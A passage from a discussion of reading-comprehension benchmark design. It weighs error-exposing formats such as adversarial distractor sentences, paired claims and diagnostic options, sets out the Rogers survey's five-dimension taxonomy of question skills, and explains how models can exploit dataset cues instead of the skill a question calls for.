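A possible defence of existing formats is that a test can be useful without a theory of understanding, as long as it exposes errors. Jia and Liang added sentences to passages and showed that span models would accept "Jeff Dean" as a Super Bowl quarterback. NoCha's paired claims revealed that models gave the same verdict on two contradictory statements, and STARC's wrong options show whether a reader misread the right sentence or looked in the wrong place. On this view, a good format ensures that a misreading leads to a recognisable wrong answer.

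Dunietz and colleagues accept part of this. They consider tests of particular skills useful for analysing errors, but not as the main measure of performance. In any format, a misreading shows up only if someone has written a question about it, and people rarely think to ask some questions, such as whether it is still raining. The reply is therefore a good reason to keep several formats, but not a guide to which questions a test should include.

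The survey by Rogers and colleagues offers a broader list to choose from. It describes a question along five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Inference | How the answer follows from the text, and how strongly the text supports it |
| Retrieval | Whether an answer exists, and where to look for it |
| Interpreting and manipulating input | Language, numbers and sets, including arithmetic |
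| World modelling | Space, time, causes, motives, and who knows what |
| Multi-step reasoning | Combining several facts or several of the other skills |

World modelling includes the four groups from Dunietz and colleagues, plus characters' beliefs. The dimensions are independent, so one question can involve all of them. In the RACE story about Alice, a reader has to find her later explanation, infer that her first excuse was false, and work out what she knew when she looked at the envelope. This description applies whether the question has four answer options or none.

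A model may be able to answer a question without the skill that the question calls for. Rogers and colleagues give the example of a question about what a pronoun refers to, containing a word that usually appears in that dataset when the first option is correct. A model could use that word to answer correctly even if it can't work out what pronouns refer to. They conclude that the skill a question requires depends on the rest of the dataset as well as on the question, and that a model may use a different method after training on a different split of the data, or even in a second training run. For the same reason, the percentages that Sugawara and colleagues measured with BERT don't carry over automatically to a newer model. Researchers have to remove the passage, scramble it or change its facts again for each new model, and compare the results with that model's ordinary score.
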